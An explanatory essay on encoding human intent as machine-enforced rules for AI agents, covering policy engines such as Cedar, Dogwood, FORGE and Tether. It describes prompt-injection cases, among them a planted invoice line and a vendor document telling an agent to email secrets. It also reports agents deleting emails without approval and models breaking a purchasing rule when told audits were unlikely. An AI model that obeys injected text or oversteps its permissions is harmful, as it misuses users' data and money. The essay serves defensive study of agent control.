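# Encoding Human Intent in Machine-Enforced Rules for AI Systems

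## From a person's wish to a rule that a machine enforces

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task described in ordinary language by calling software tools, often over many steps. The tools might read a database, send an email, run code or pay a bill. In a tool call, the model writes the tool's name and the values to use (for a payment, the payee and the amount), and conventional software runs the tool. No programmer fixes the sequence of calls beforehand. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the same agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task, sometimes a handful and sometimes thousands, so there is no single behaviour to inspect before deployment.

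The intent of people who deploy an agent covers everything they want it to do and not to do, including what they have not said. A written policy usually captures some of this intent by stating in ordinary language what the agent may, must or must not do. A formal rule is written in a language with exact semantics, so a program can evaluate it without judgement. The main question throughout the subject is how much of the original intent the formal rule preserves.

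### Why a rule in the prompt does not guarantee compliance

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to paste the written policy into its system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. This often works. In the experiments in *Governance Decay* (2026), no model violated a policy while the policy's full text stayed in the context, the text that a model processes at one time. But a prompt only makes some actions less likely and, as Kaptein and colleagues observe, cannot stop an action once the model has proposed it.

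How much a rule in the prompt reduces violations depends on the model and on what else is in the prompt. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company purchasing assistant, with a regulation in the system prompt that required certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. Certified vendors cost nearly twice as much as the others and delivered later. When the regulation was a plain command that didn't mention penalties, ten of the twelve models scored 100% compliance. When the prompt also said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 100% to 34%, while five models stayed at 100%. Over the same range of conditions, overall compliance ran from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. The experiment applied pressure on purpose, so these figures don't estimate everyday rule-breaking, but they show that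 the same sentence can greatly change one model's compliance and barely affect another's. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a test of models that help respond to security incidents, adding the same policy text to the prompt slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 and sharply increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The rule can also disappear during a long session. When a conversation outgrows the context, software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. The agent never deleted emails without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions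 to 13.

The experiment copied a real incident. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Goldman (2026) reports that an agent deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but then lost her instruction to ask first. The OECD's incident entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Summaries seem especially likely to drop prohibitions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines 44 real sessions in which summaries lost 6.2% of users' requirements about what to build and 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone.

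Some apparent disobedience therefore occurs because the policy has been lost from the model's context. *Governance Decay* isolates this effect in one of its ablations. One model violated the policy in 60% of runs when its summary omitted the policy, and in none when the policy was restored to the same summary.

Prompt injection is harder to repair. The term refers to text planted in a document or web page that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction, such as a line in an invoice that directs payment to a different account. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to language models taking in everything as text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone without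 its privileges can talk into misusing them. The agency has also warned that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*).

### The policy engine

These are the reasons to take the decision away from the model. A policy engine is a program that checks a proposed action against rules and returns allow or deny. It needs an interception point between the agent and its tools, where each tool call waits for the decision. In AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a commercial example, that point is a gateway that carries the agent's traffic to its tools, and the engine behind it makes the decision outside the agent's code. An injected instruction may still change what the agent requests, but it does not change the rules the engine applies to that request.

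Where the engine sits in the system matters more than which engine is used. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance, where every action must pass the engine before it runs, from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the engine itself and may skip the call. They also distinguish engines that evaluate an action before it runs from those that only read the logs later. The second kind can raise an alarm about a payment but cannot prevent it.

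The engine bases its decision on who is asking, which tool the call names, what the call would act on, and the values in the call. A schema declares which users, actions, resources and attributes rules may mention, so no rule can test an attribute missing from the schema. Some rules are stateful, meaning that their result also depends on what happened earlier in the session. For example, reading a customer database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but emailing an outsider straight after reading the database may be a leak.

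Finally, Cedar and several other rule languages block actions by default. They follow the deny-overrides convention, in which an action runs only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it, so an engine with no rules blocks everything. Someone writing rules who forgets a permission will soon notice, because the agent cannot do its job. A permission that is too broad causes no such failure, so it can go unnoticed.

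The design is far older than language models. In 1972 a planning study that James P. Anderson wrote for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access a program attempts, resists tampering, and is small enough for people to verify. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) notes that current defences for agents restate such principles, including complete mediation (check every access) and least privilege (give each component no more power than it needs). Access-control languages such as XACML, which the standards body OASIS published in 2003, moved permissions out of application code into separate documents, with conventions like deny-overrides to settle conflicts between rules. Engineers later began to keep such rules under version control and run automated tests on them, as they do with other software, and called the practice policy as code.

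### One payment rule in five steps

A company might give its accounts agent this instruction: "The agent may pay invoices only in business hours, and only approved ones, unless the request comes from the office network." The example adapts a requirement from Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, in which a finance manager pays the invoices.

A person has a wish before they write the sentence that expresses it. For example, a finance director wants the agent to pay suppliers and nobody else. The director presumably also wants the agent not to pay the same invoice twice, but never thought to mention it because a human clerk would not need telling. Because this wish was never stated, no later step includes it, and the agent can pay an invoice twice even if every later step is done perfectly.

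The second step is the sentence itself, which is ambiguous here. It could mean that the office network lifts only the need for approval, or that it lifts the limit on hours too. Zhou and colleagues mean the narrow version. In their full example, requests outside business hours are always refused, and during business hours a request from the network succeeds whether or not anyone has approved the invoice. Unlike a clerk, who could ask what the sentence meant, a program applies whichever reading the rule's author happened to choose. That choice can matter a great deal. When Yu and colleagues measured how often an airline service agent's changes to bookings and other records broke its written policy, they got 66.3% on one reading of the clause about customer confirmation and 36.8% on a more permissive one.

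Third comes the formal rule. On the narrow reading it is short:

*allow the payment if* business hours **and** (office network **or** invoice approved)

The risk is mistranslation, in which a computer accepts a rule that doesn't mean what the person intended. This can happen if the rule's author writes the network exception as a separate permission and leaves out the hours.

The fourth step supplies facts at run time, because the engine does not detect any of the formula's three conditions itself. In the data that Zhou and colleagues use, the time and network conditions can be simple true-or-false fields that the surrounding application fills in. If the server is set to another country's time, or remote-access software makes a laptop at home look like one in the office, the engine will apply a correct rule to a false fact. The agent is a particularly unreliable source of facts, since a manipulated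 agent will report whatever suits the manipulation. The engine that Yu and colleagues built accepts facts only from real tool results and from what the user types. Even then, an agent with permission to edit the invoice database could mark its own invoices as approved.

The last step is the decision. At 9:40 p.m., the agent asks, from the office network, to pay an unapproved invoice. The hours condition fails, the engine returns deny, and the payment tool never runs. This step can fail if an action never passes the checkpoint. An agent that can run code might write a script that contacts the payment service directly, and the engine would have nothing to evaluate. Kaptein and colleagues concede that interception assumes an architecture that keeps the agent inside the governed environment, and they list complete interception as an open problem. The AWS service likewise evaluates only the traffic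 that goes through its gateway.

### Fidelity

These failures have different causes, but most of them appear as a difference between two sets of requests. Let *M* be the set of requests that a rule is meant to allow, and *R* the set that it does allow. Fidelity is how closely *R* matches *M*. Over-permission occurs when the rule allows requests outside *M*, and over-refusal occurs when it blocks requests in *M*. The payment example has only three yes-or-no facts, so it is small enough to write out.

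| Business hours | Invoice approved | Office network | Network lifts approval only | Network lifts approval and hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | yes | no | allow | allow |
| yes | no | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | no | no | deny | deny |
| no | yes | yes | deny | allow |
| no | yes | no | deny | deny |
| no | no | yes | deny | allow |
| no | no | no | deny | deny |

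The readings disagree on two of the eight rows, both for requests made from the office at night. If the director meant the narrow reading and the rule encodes the broad one, allowing those two requests is over-permission. In the opposite case, refusing them is over-refusal. The rule's text doesn't show which reading the director meant. The same comparison works for a stateful rule, except that each row is a request together with the history that led up to it.

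Real schemas have far too many combinations to list, so a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, looks for requests on which the rule and its intended meaning disagree. Zhou and colleagues use it to check for both too much and too little permission. A ceiling check tests whether the rule allows anything beyond an upper bound, and a floor check tests whether it allows everything that it must. When either fails, the solver can usually return a counterexample, a concrete request that shows the disagreement. They add a third check that at least one legitimate request gets through, which catches a rule that never allows too much but is useless because it refuses everything.

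*M* exists only in people's heads, so the solver compares the rule with a stand-in, in this case a set of reference policies that a language-model pipeline drew up from the written requirement. Any proof of fidelity is therefore about the rule's fidelity to those references, not to *M*. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the solver cannot establish whether the references are faithful, and they rely on people and models to review a sample.

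### Two test suites and five views

Much of the evidence on agents and rules comes from two test suites. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the agent is a customer-service representative for an airline, a retailer or a telecom company. It has a written policy to follow, and another language model plays the customer. Automatic checks, such as whether the company's database ends up in the right state, score each of the 279 tasks. Small differences between older scores are somewhat suspect, because Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench lists known faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and the successor, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, includes corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

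AgentDojo, a test suite by Debenedetti and colleagues, gives an agent ordinary tasks in a simulated office, chat service, travel agency or bank, and hides an attacker's instructions in the data its tools return. It scores whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. The first version had 629 attack cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900.

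Researchers and engineers disagree about when, between wish and decision, a person's intent should become a rule, and about who or what should convert it. One view is that people should write the rules in a formal language and have a separate program enforce them. A second is that a language model should translate an organisation's existing written policy into formal rules. A third is that new rules should be generated for each task, so that an agent asked to pay one bill has permission to pay that bill and little else. A fourth is that rules should stay in ordinary language and a judge model should apply them case by case. A judge model is a language model that decides whether another model's proposed action complies with a policy. A fifth view is that no set of rules captures everything its authors mean, however carefully it is written or translated.

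## First view: people write rules in a formal language and a separate program enforces them

People who hold this view assume that the model will sometimes misbehave and that nobody can predict when. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* treats the model as untrusted and puts the check outside it, so that the check works regardless of why the model proposed an action. The title of Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026) expresses the same idea. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, and their monitor, FORGE, does not depend on the model recognising an attack or obeying a security prompt.

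A language with exact semantics has three advantages that a second model in the same position could not offer. The engine gives identical requests identical answers. It bases its decision only on fields such as the payee and the amount, so a claim in the vendor's document or the customer's message that a transfer is urgent and pre-approved has no effect. And because a rule is a formula, people can work out what it allows before any agent runs under it.

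AWS also explains why it rejects the alternatives. A fixed workflow removes the uncertainty but defeats the purpose of using a model. People who must approve every action get tired of doing so. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable than instructions in a prompt, but they are hard to audit when spread across many tools.

### Cedar: rules about a single request

AWS released the rule language Cedar as open source in May 2023. AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) presents it as a way to keep permissions separate from application code. A Cedar rule starts with `permit` or `forbid` and then gives a principal (who is asking), an action, and a resource (what the action affects). Conditions follow in `when` or `unless` clauses.

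To write the payment rule from the earlier example, someone first declares a schema:

```
entity Agent;
entity Invoice = { approved: Bool };
action payInvoice appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Invoice],
  context: { businessHours: Bool, officeNetwork: Bool }
};
```

On the narrow reading, where the office network lifts only the need for approval, the rule is:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts",
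  action == Action::"payInvoice",
  resource
)
when {
  context.businessHours &&
  (context.officeNetwork || resource.approved)
};
```

Here `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or". This one rule is enough, because Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits. If the author misspells `approved`, a validator compares the rule with the schema and rejects it before it reaches the engine.

Copying the director's "unless" into Cedar's `unless` would be a mistake. In the director's sentence, the word adds a condition that allows more payments, whereas in a Cedar permission it adds one that excludes requests. A permission with `when { context.businessHours && resource.approved } unless { context.officeNetwork }` would never let the agent pay an invoice from the office. AWS offers `unless` as evidence that Cedar reads like ordinary business language. The two meanings do match in AWS's example, where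 Platinum customers get a discount on 50 or more items unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products.

Writing the exception as a separate permission, the mistranslation mentioned earlier, produces the broad reading:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"payInvoice", resource)
when { context.businessHours && resource.approved };

permit (principal, action == Action::"payInvoice", resource)
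when { context.officeNetwork };
```

Either permission is enough on its own, so the office network now lifts the limit on hours as well. The author can repair this without touching either rule, by adding a prohibition:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"payInvoice", resource)
unless { context.businessHours };
```

Under deny-overrides, the prohibition overrides both permissions at night and has no effect during the day. In any order, these three rules together allow the accounts agent to make exactly the same payments as the single rule above does.

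Cedar has no loops or stored state, so evaluation always ends, usually in time proportional to the size of the input, and Cedar's analysis tools can translate every rule into a logical formula for a solver. If *b* stands for business hours, *a* for an approved invoice and *n* for the office network, the single rule becomes *b* ∧ (*n* ∨ *a*), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The two permissions without the prohibition become (*b* ∧ *a*) ∨ *n*. The solver searches for values that satisfy the pair of permissions but not the single rule, and finds *n* true and *b* false, which is a payment from the office at night. It finds no payment that only the single rule allows, which proves that the pair allows everything the single rule does.

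Real rules also compare amounts, dates and lists of products, and people have poor intuitions about such rules. In one of AWS's examples, a rule gives a discount on orders of 50 or more items unless the order contains limited-edition products. An editor then restricts the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This narrower exception lets an order for 73 limited-edition items get the discount, even though adding a condition looks like tightening the rule. Cedar's comparison tool identifies the new version as more permissive. Cedar's tools also catch a refund rule that never applies because it requires a customer to be Gold and Platinum at once, and a prohibition on refunds under $500 that cancels a permission for refunds under $100.

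All of these mistakes are visible in the rules themselves. But if someone writes a refund limit of $5,000 when the manager meant $500, the formula is still well-formed, and analyzing it alone won't reveal the error.

AWS's gateway also uses Cedar before the agent tries to call a tool. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the current rules would always deny, so the model receives no information about them.

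### Dogwood: rules about a session

Cedar bases each decision only on the current request, so on its own it cannot express conditions such as "get approval first" or "no more than $5,000 in total". In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that adds such conditions to Cedar. Dogwood's interpreter looks up the session's history, puts the result in a field of the request, and passes the request to Cedar for the decision (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*). Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule.

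The next rule shortens the names in an example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*. It allows a transfer only if the agent has looked up the balance of the destination account within the past hour:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    Action::"get_account_balance"::response {
      eventResource: resource,
      output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
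    }
};
```

The condition searches the history for a `response` event, which the engine records when a tool call succeeds. Its last line requires the account number in the transfer request to match the one the lookup returned. A transfer therefore fails if there was no earlier lookup or if the lookup was for a different account. The author also has to permit `get_account_balance`. Otherwise the engine refuses the lookup and records an error instead of a response, and no transfer can go through.

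This rule stops the agent from sending money to an account number it made up. It does not check whether the balance is large enough or whether anyone wanted the transfer. An injected instruction that named a real customer could lead the agent to look up that customer's account and pay into it, and the rule would allow both steps.

Rules about history also depend on timing, which is easy to get wrong. InfoQ retells AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on transfers. If the rule adds up completed transfers, three simultaneous $2,000 requests all pass, because none has completed when the engine checks the others. If the rule adds up requests instead, the engine refuses the third. But the history of requests already includes the current one, so a rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of any earlier transfer request would match the current request and block every transfer.

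A Dogwood rule could capture the finance director's unspoken wish that the agent not pay an invoice twice. It would forbid a payment if the history already contained one with the same invoice number. But according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can check only the last 24 hours of the current session, so the rule would allow a duplicate payment in tomorrow's session. The software that calls the gateway also chooses the session's identifier, and AWS warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session. An invoice attribute recording whether it has been paid would work better here, and plain Cedar could test it.

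The larger drawback is that Cedar's solver-based tools cannot analyse conditions about history, which is why AWS says it made Dogwood a separate language. An organisation that adopts Dogwood can write rules about sequences but cannot prove what those rules allow.

### FORGE: rules about what influenced what

The order of events is sometimes not enough to tell whether a secret has leaked. An agent may read a secret file and later send an unrelated email, or it may copy the secret into its notes, and a second agent may use those notes to write the email. FORGE therefore keeps a graph with an edge from each event to any later event it may have influenced. People write the rules in Datalog, a language from database research in which a program consists of facts and rules for deriving more facts.

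In Palumbo and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an attacker.

| Event | What happens | Facts recorded |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | The user asks for the summary | |
| v2 | The agent opens the vendor's document | |
| v3 | The file system returns it, planted instruction included | `UntrustedInput(v3)` |
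| v4 | The agent opens a secret internal file | |
| v5 | The file system returns the contents | `SensitiveInput(v5)` |
| v6 | The agent tries to email an outside address | `ExternalSend(v6)`, `DependsOn(v6, v3)`, `DependsOn(v6, v5)` |

The policy has five rules. Read `:-` as "if" and a comma as "and":

```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
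HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

The vendor's document is untrusted input, so the engine derives `Tainted(v3)`. The email depends on v3, so the engine also derives `Tainted(v6)`. In the same way, the secret file leads to `HasSecret(v5)` and then `HasSecret(v6)`. The email is also an external send, so all three conditions of the last rule hold and the engine derives `Deny(v6)`. FORGE blocks the email before it is sent and returns the reason to the agent.

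If the agent had never opened the secret file, the engine could not derive `HasSecret(v6)` and this rule would not stop the email. It also would not stop an email that carried the secret file but depended on no untrusted input. The rules for `Tainted` and `HasSecret` refer to themselves, so they follow a chain of any length, even through several agents, whereas Dogwood's conditions reach back only a fixed number of steps.

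Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so a gap in the record can change what a rule allows. If FORGE failed to record the link between v5 and v6, the email would go out. But if a rule denied access to a protected service unless the record contained an approval, a missing record would lead to a refusal. People writing rules can therefore choose whether a missing record allows or blocks an action, but they have to think of this when they write the rule.

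The graph also overstates influence. Nobody can see which parts of a conversation shaped a model's next message, so FORGE records that the message depends on everything before it. Once an agent has read both files, the rules above block all its later emails to outsiders, even a lunch invitation. Palumbo and colleagues accept the extra links because they can only cause more blocking, while a missing link can hide a leak. In their AgentDojo tests, a more selective set of rules cut successful attacks to below 1%, but the agent finished fewer ordinary tasks.

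### What a monitor can enforce

Two decades before these systems, Fred Schneider of Cornell University studied what such mechanisms could enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor can use information about what has happened so far, but not about what will happen later or what the program might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are policies requiring that some bad thing never happens.

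More exactly, let Γ be the set of acceptable runs of a program. Γ is a safety property if every unacceptable run σ has a finite beginning that no continuation can redeem:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every send in the second state. Any run that breaks the ban does so at an identifiable step.

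In another example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can block everything the seller does except providing the service, but if the seller stops acting, the monitor cannot make the service happen. The same problem arises with the accounts agent. "Never pay an unapproved invoice" is a safety property, but "Pay every approved invoice" is not, because the agent could always still pay later. Adding a 30-day deadline makes it a safety property, since an approved invoice still unpaid on day 31 is an identifiable failure. The monitor still cannot enforce the deadline because, as Schneider points out, refusing actions does not stop time from passing.

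Refusing more actions never breaks a safety property, so an engine that denies everything satisfies every such policy. A record of zero violations is therefore poor evidence that a set of rules is good. A monitor also cannot directly check whether information flowed from a file to an email, because that depends partly on what the email would have contained had the file been different, and the monitor observes only one run. Monitors meant to control information flow instead enforce a stricter policy that blocks leaks along with some harmless actions, such as the lunch invitation FORGE refused.

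Telling the agent why the engine refused may help it fix the problem and try again, for example by getting the missing approval. Schneider found that notifying the program instead of halting it does not let a monitor enforce any additional policies.

Monitors that can change what a program does can enforce more policies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can pretend to accept a series of actions, hold them back, and release them all once the series is complete, as a database does with a transaction. It can therefore enforce the policy that any program that acts must eventually write an audit record, because no action takes effect until the record appears. But this technique fails when the program needs a real response from outside to continue.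 In the paper's example, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should never have gone out. Much of what people want agents to do also depends on real responses from outside.

In *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić study enforcers that can cause actions as well as suppress them. Dogwood's core is a subset of the logic they use, and AWS plans for Dogwood to support rules about what must eventually happen. An engine that could cause a payment would need the right amount and payee, and authority to spend the money, so mistakes in its rules would do more harm than a refusal.

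### What Tether proves about the engine

A bug in the engine can cause even a correct rule to be enforced wrongly. In *Cedar*, Hicks describes how Cedar's developers wrote a formal model of its engine in Dafny, a programming language with support for proofs. They prove properties of the model, then run millions of automated tests to check that the engine they ship, written in Rust, gives the same answers as the model.

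*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026), from a team mostly at Google DeepMind, guards agents that type commands into a terminal. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, uses the operating system's records to work out what the command did, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. It also labels every file, for example as Public or Sensitive. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then repeats the upload. Copying gives the report the inventory's label, so Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, although the two commands are identical.

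The team wrote the engine in Lean 4, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. The engine runs the same definitions that the proofs are about, so no separate version can drift away from them. Sistla and colleagues proved four properties:

- Adding a permissive rule to a policy never cancels a denial.
- If one policy requires another, nothing else in it can override the required policy's denials.
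- The order in which rules appear never changes a decision.
- A refused action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges as they were.

These hold for every policy in the language. The team also proved seven properties of one 24-rule policy, which hold for action sequences of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context. Tether keeps a running label for everything the agent has read, and the proof assumes this label starts no higher than Sensitive, the level below Secret. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise the label, and the rules block both when the data is Secret. No allowed action can therefore raise the label to Secret, so no sequence of allowed actions can either. A language model wrote the proofs, but Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step.

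The proofs take as given Tether's list of the actions a command performed. They do not cover the software that produces the list, which is where the bugs turned up. The team tested this software by performing the same file operations in many different ways and by having another model try to get past it. The attacking model succeeded 40% of the time against an early version, which missed some ways of linking files, and never against the third version.

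On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. These figures are favourable to Tether because they include only runs whose every action it can model, and because the team refined the policy using benchmark runs. Sistla and colleagues also estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need something that can judge content. For example, no rule about files and network addresses would catch an agent writing malicious code in a file it has permission to edit.

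### The guarantee and its three conditions

According to Palumbo and colleagues, enforcement guarantees that no action the rules deny will run, as long as every action the policy covers reaches the monitor before it takes effect and the facts given to the monitor are true. They exclude policies that would let the agent alter the policy or the monitor.

People usually want a stronger guarantee, that no action they meant to forbid will run. This requires a third condition, that the rules deny every such action. Palumbo and colleagues assume this condition, so their guarantee doesn't cover harm from actions that the policy permits.

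Interception is mostly an engineering problem, though a hard one. FORGE covers the functions that common agent software uses to call tools, along with two popular libraries for web requests, but code that opens a network connection at a lower level bypasses it. Schneider likewise warned that the ban on sending after reading works only if the monitor recognises every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

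It is hard to ensure that the facts a rule checks are true, because some of them come from the model. AWS distinguishes a customer's tier, which comes from a login token that the model cannot change, from the values in a tool call, which the model writes. It argues that rules can safely constrain those values as well. This is right for amounts. If a rule caps refunds at $500 and the model writes $400, the tool refunds $400. But another of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which is also a value in the tool call. If the model writes a recent date for an old order, the rule will not stop the refund, and only a further check against the order database would. FORGE also allows rules to consult classifiers, whose outputs may be wrong even though the engine applies the rules exactly.

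The main objection to this view is that the third condition is the hard part, so assuming it leaves most of the original problem unsolved. The engine can guarantee only that the rules are enforced, and a person still has to get the rules right. Palumbo and colleagues concede that enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent" when a policy omits a condition. Sistla and colleagues call writing realistic policies tedious and error-prone, and note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took around five years to develop. They wrote their own policy with repeated help from a language model. AWS also lets a model draft Cedar rules from ordinary language.

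Defenders of formal rules reply that people can at least inspect a written rule. A reviewer can read it, compare it with last month's version, or use a solver to find a request that the rule allows but shouldn't. When someone corrects an error, the correction holds for every later request of that kind, whereas a change to a model's prompt may fail on the next similar case. The night-time payment from the office shows the advantage of inspection. The director may never have considered that case, but can say whether it is acceptable as soon as they see it.

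Inspection works less well on omissions, because a solver checks only what people ask it to check. It will not detect that the agent can pay an invoice twice unless someone thinks to test for that. Schneider advised deriving consequences from the formal version, trying it out on particular scenarios, and looking for results that conflict with the informal requirement. For the accounts agent, that could mean showing the director a sample of the payments the rules allow, including two for the same invoice.

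## Second view: a model translates written policy into formal rules

Most organisations already have policies written in prose for their staff. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes LoanLogics, a mortgage-audit company that wants its agents to follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Rewriting them all in Cedar by hand would take a long time, and the people who know the policies often don't know Cedar.

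People who hold the second view still want a separate engine to enforce formal rules, but they want a language model to translate the written policy into those rules and people to check the result. This translation is known as autoformalisation. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* presents it as a way to avoid learning the syntax of Cedar, a policy language. Hand-coding can also leave out much of a policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reports that Hong and colleagues wrote an 88-rule safety policy for agents that use medical records, but hand-coded enforcement for only 23 of the rules.

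### How a sentence becomes a rule

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the example of a bank whose agent verifies callers, moves money and refunds disputed charges. One sentence in the bank's policy allows refunds only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. UTC, and only up to $2,500. Most translation systems would take this sentence through similar steps.

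Software first builds the schema from the definitions of the agent's tools. Developers often write these definitions in a standard format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lists each tool's name and inputs. The bank's refund tool takes an account, a charge number and an amount, so rules about refunds can refer to those three fields by exactly those names. This step needs no language model, and later checks can use the schema to catch invented tools and fields.

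A model then splits the document into separate rules and sets aside any that the rule language can't express. One of AWS's examples is an instruction to "exercise sound professional judgment", which doesn't refer to a particular action or field. This sorting happens before drafting because translating such a sentence might produce a rule that passes every check but enforces something other than what the sentence meant.

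Next, the model drafts a formal version of each remaining rule. Slightly rearranged and with shorter names, the refund rule that AWS's tool produced is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
  context.input.amount <= 2500 &&
  context.system.now.toTime() >= duration("9h") &&
  context.system.now.toTime() <= duration("17h")
};
```

Software then checks the model's rules. A parser checks the syntax, and a validator compares every name with the schema. In some systems, a solver also looks for rules that never apply, always apply or cancel each other out. AWS gives the example of a faulty rule that grants a discount if an order has at least 100 items, has fewer than 100, or comes from a Platinum customer. Every order qualifies under that rule. When a check fails, the software returns the error to the model, which tries again up to a fixed number of times.

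The refund rule passes these checks but could still be wrong. If the refund tool counts in cents, a limit of 2500 means $25. AWS warns that the document and the tool must use the same unit, but the rule is well-formed either way. Catching this kind of mistake requires comparing the rule's meaning with that of the original sentence, and the systems differ most on this step.

### Amazon's authoring tools

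AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced an AgentCore service in March that includes translation into Cedar. An administrator describes in ordinary language which tools the agent may call and under what conditions. A model drafts the rules, the validator checks them, and the solver's findings go back to the model so it can correct them. AWS says this feedback significantly improves the accuracy of the rules but gives no figure. The solver examines the whole set of rules again when the administrator attaches it to a gateway. If it finds a logical error, the operation fails with an explanation.

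The solver is good at finding rules that nobody could have meant, but it has no information about what this particular administrator meant, so AWS asks for precise sentences. Its guide recommends replacing "when the amount is reasonable" with a dollar limit, and adding brackets to "A or B and C". The guide also corrects a sentence that lets users with a certain permission update insurance coverage, adding that the policy must be active and the coverage must be for liability or collision. The original sentence was clear, but it left out these two conditions the writer had in mind, and no translator could have worked them out from the sentence.

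The model has to fill some gaps in the written policy by guessing. The bank's policy blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000, but it doesn't specify whether failed attempts count. AWS's tool counted every attempt, which AWS considers the safer reading for a cap. AWS recommends that policy authors state which they mean.

The choice between a permission and a prohibition can also change the policy. Another sentence prohibits the agent from starting a transfer unless it has verified the caller's identity for the same account within the previous 15 minutes. AWS's tool turned this into a permission that applies when the session's history contains such a verification. This works if no other rule allows transfers, because the engine then refuses unverified callers by default. But suppose the document also says "Customers may move money between their own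 accounts", and the tool turns that into a second permission. Either permission is enough on its own, so the agent could now make transfers for callers it had never verified. A search for conflicts would find nothing, because two permissions never conflict. In plain Cedar, a solver could report the narrower permission as redundant, but Cedar's solver can't analyze this rule because it depends on history. A prohibition with an `unless` clause would have enforced the requirement whatever else the document allowed, though transfers would then need a separate permission.

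AWS leaves the final judgement to people. Its tool returns each Dogwood rule next to the sentence it came from, and AWS acknowledges that validation doesn't confirm that the rule matches what its author meant. An organisation can also run the engine in a mode that only logs its decisions, which AWS suggests for testing rules before enforcing them.

AWS's newest service, Greenlight, in preview as of December 2026, gives the model more material, drafting rules from procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. It also shows which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block, Pogorelec reports. This should help people notice over-refusal. The list would not reveal a permission that is too broad, because such a permission blocks nothing, although Greenlight separately looks for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Logs are also an imperfect guide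 to intent, since they record what an agent did, which may not be what anyone wanted.

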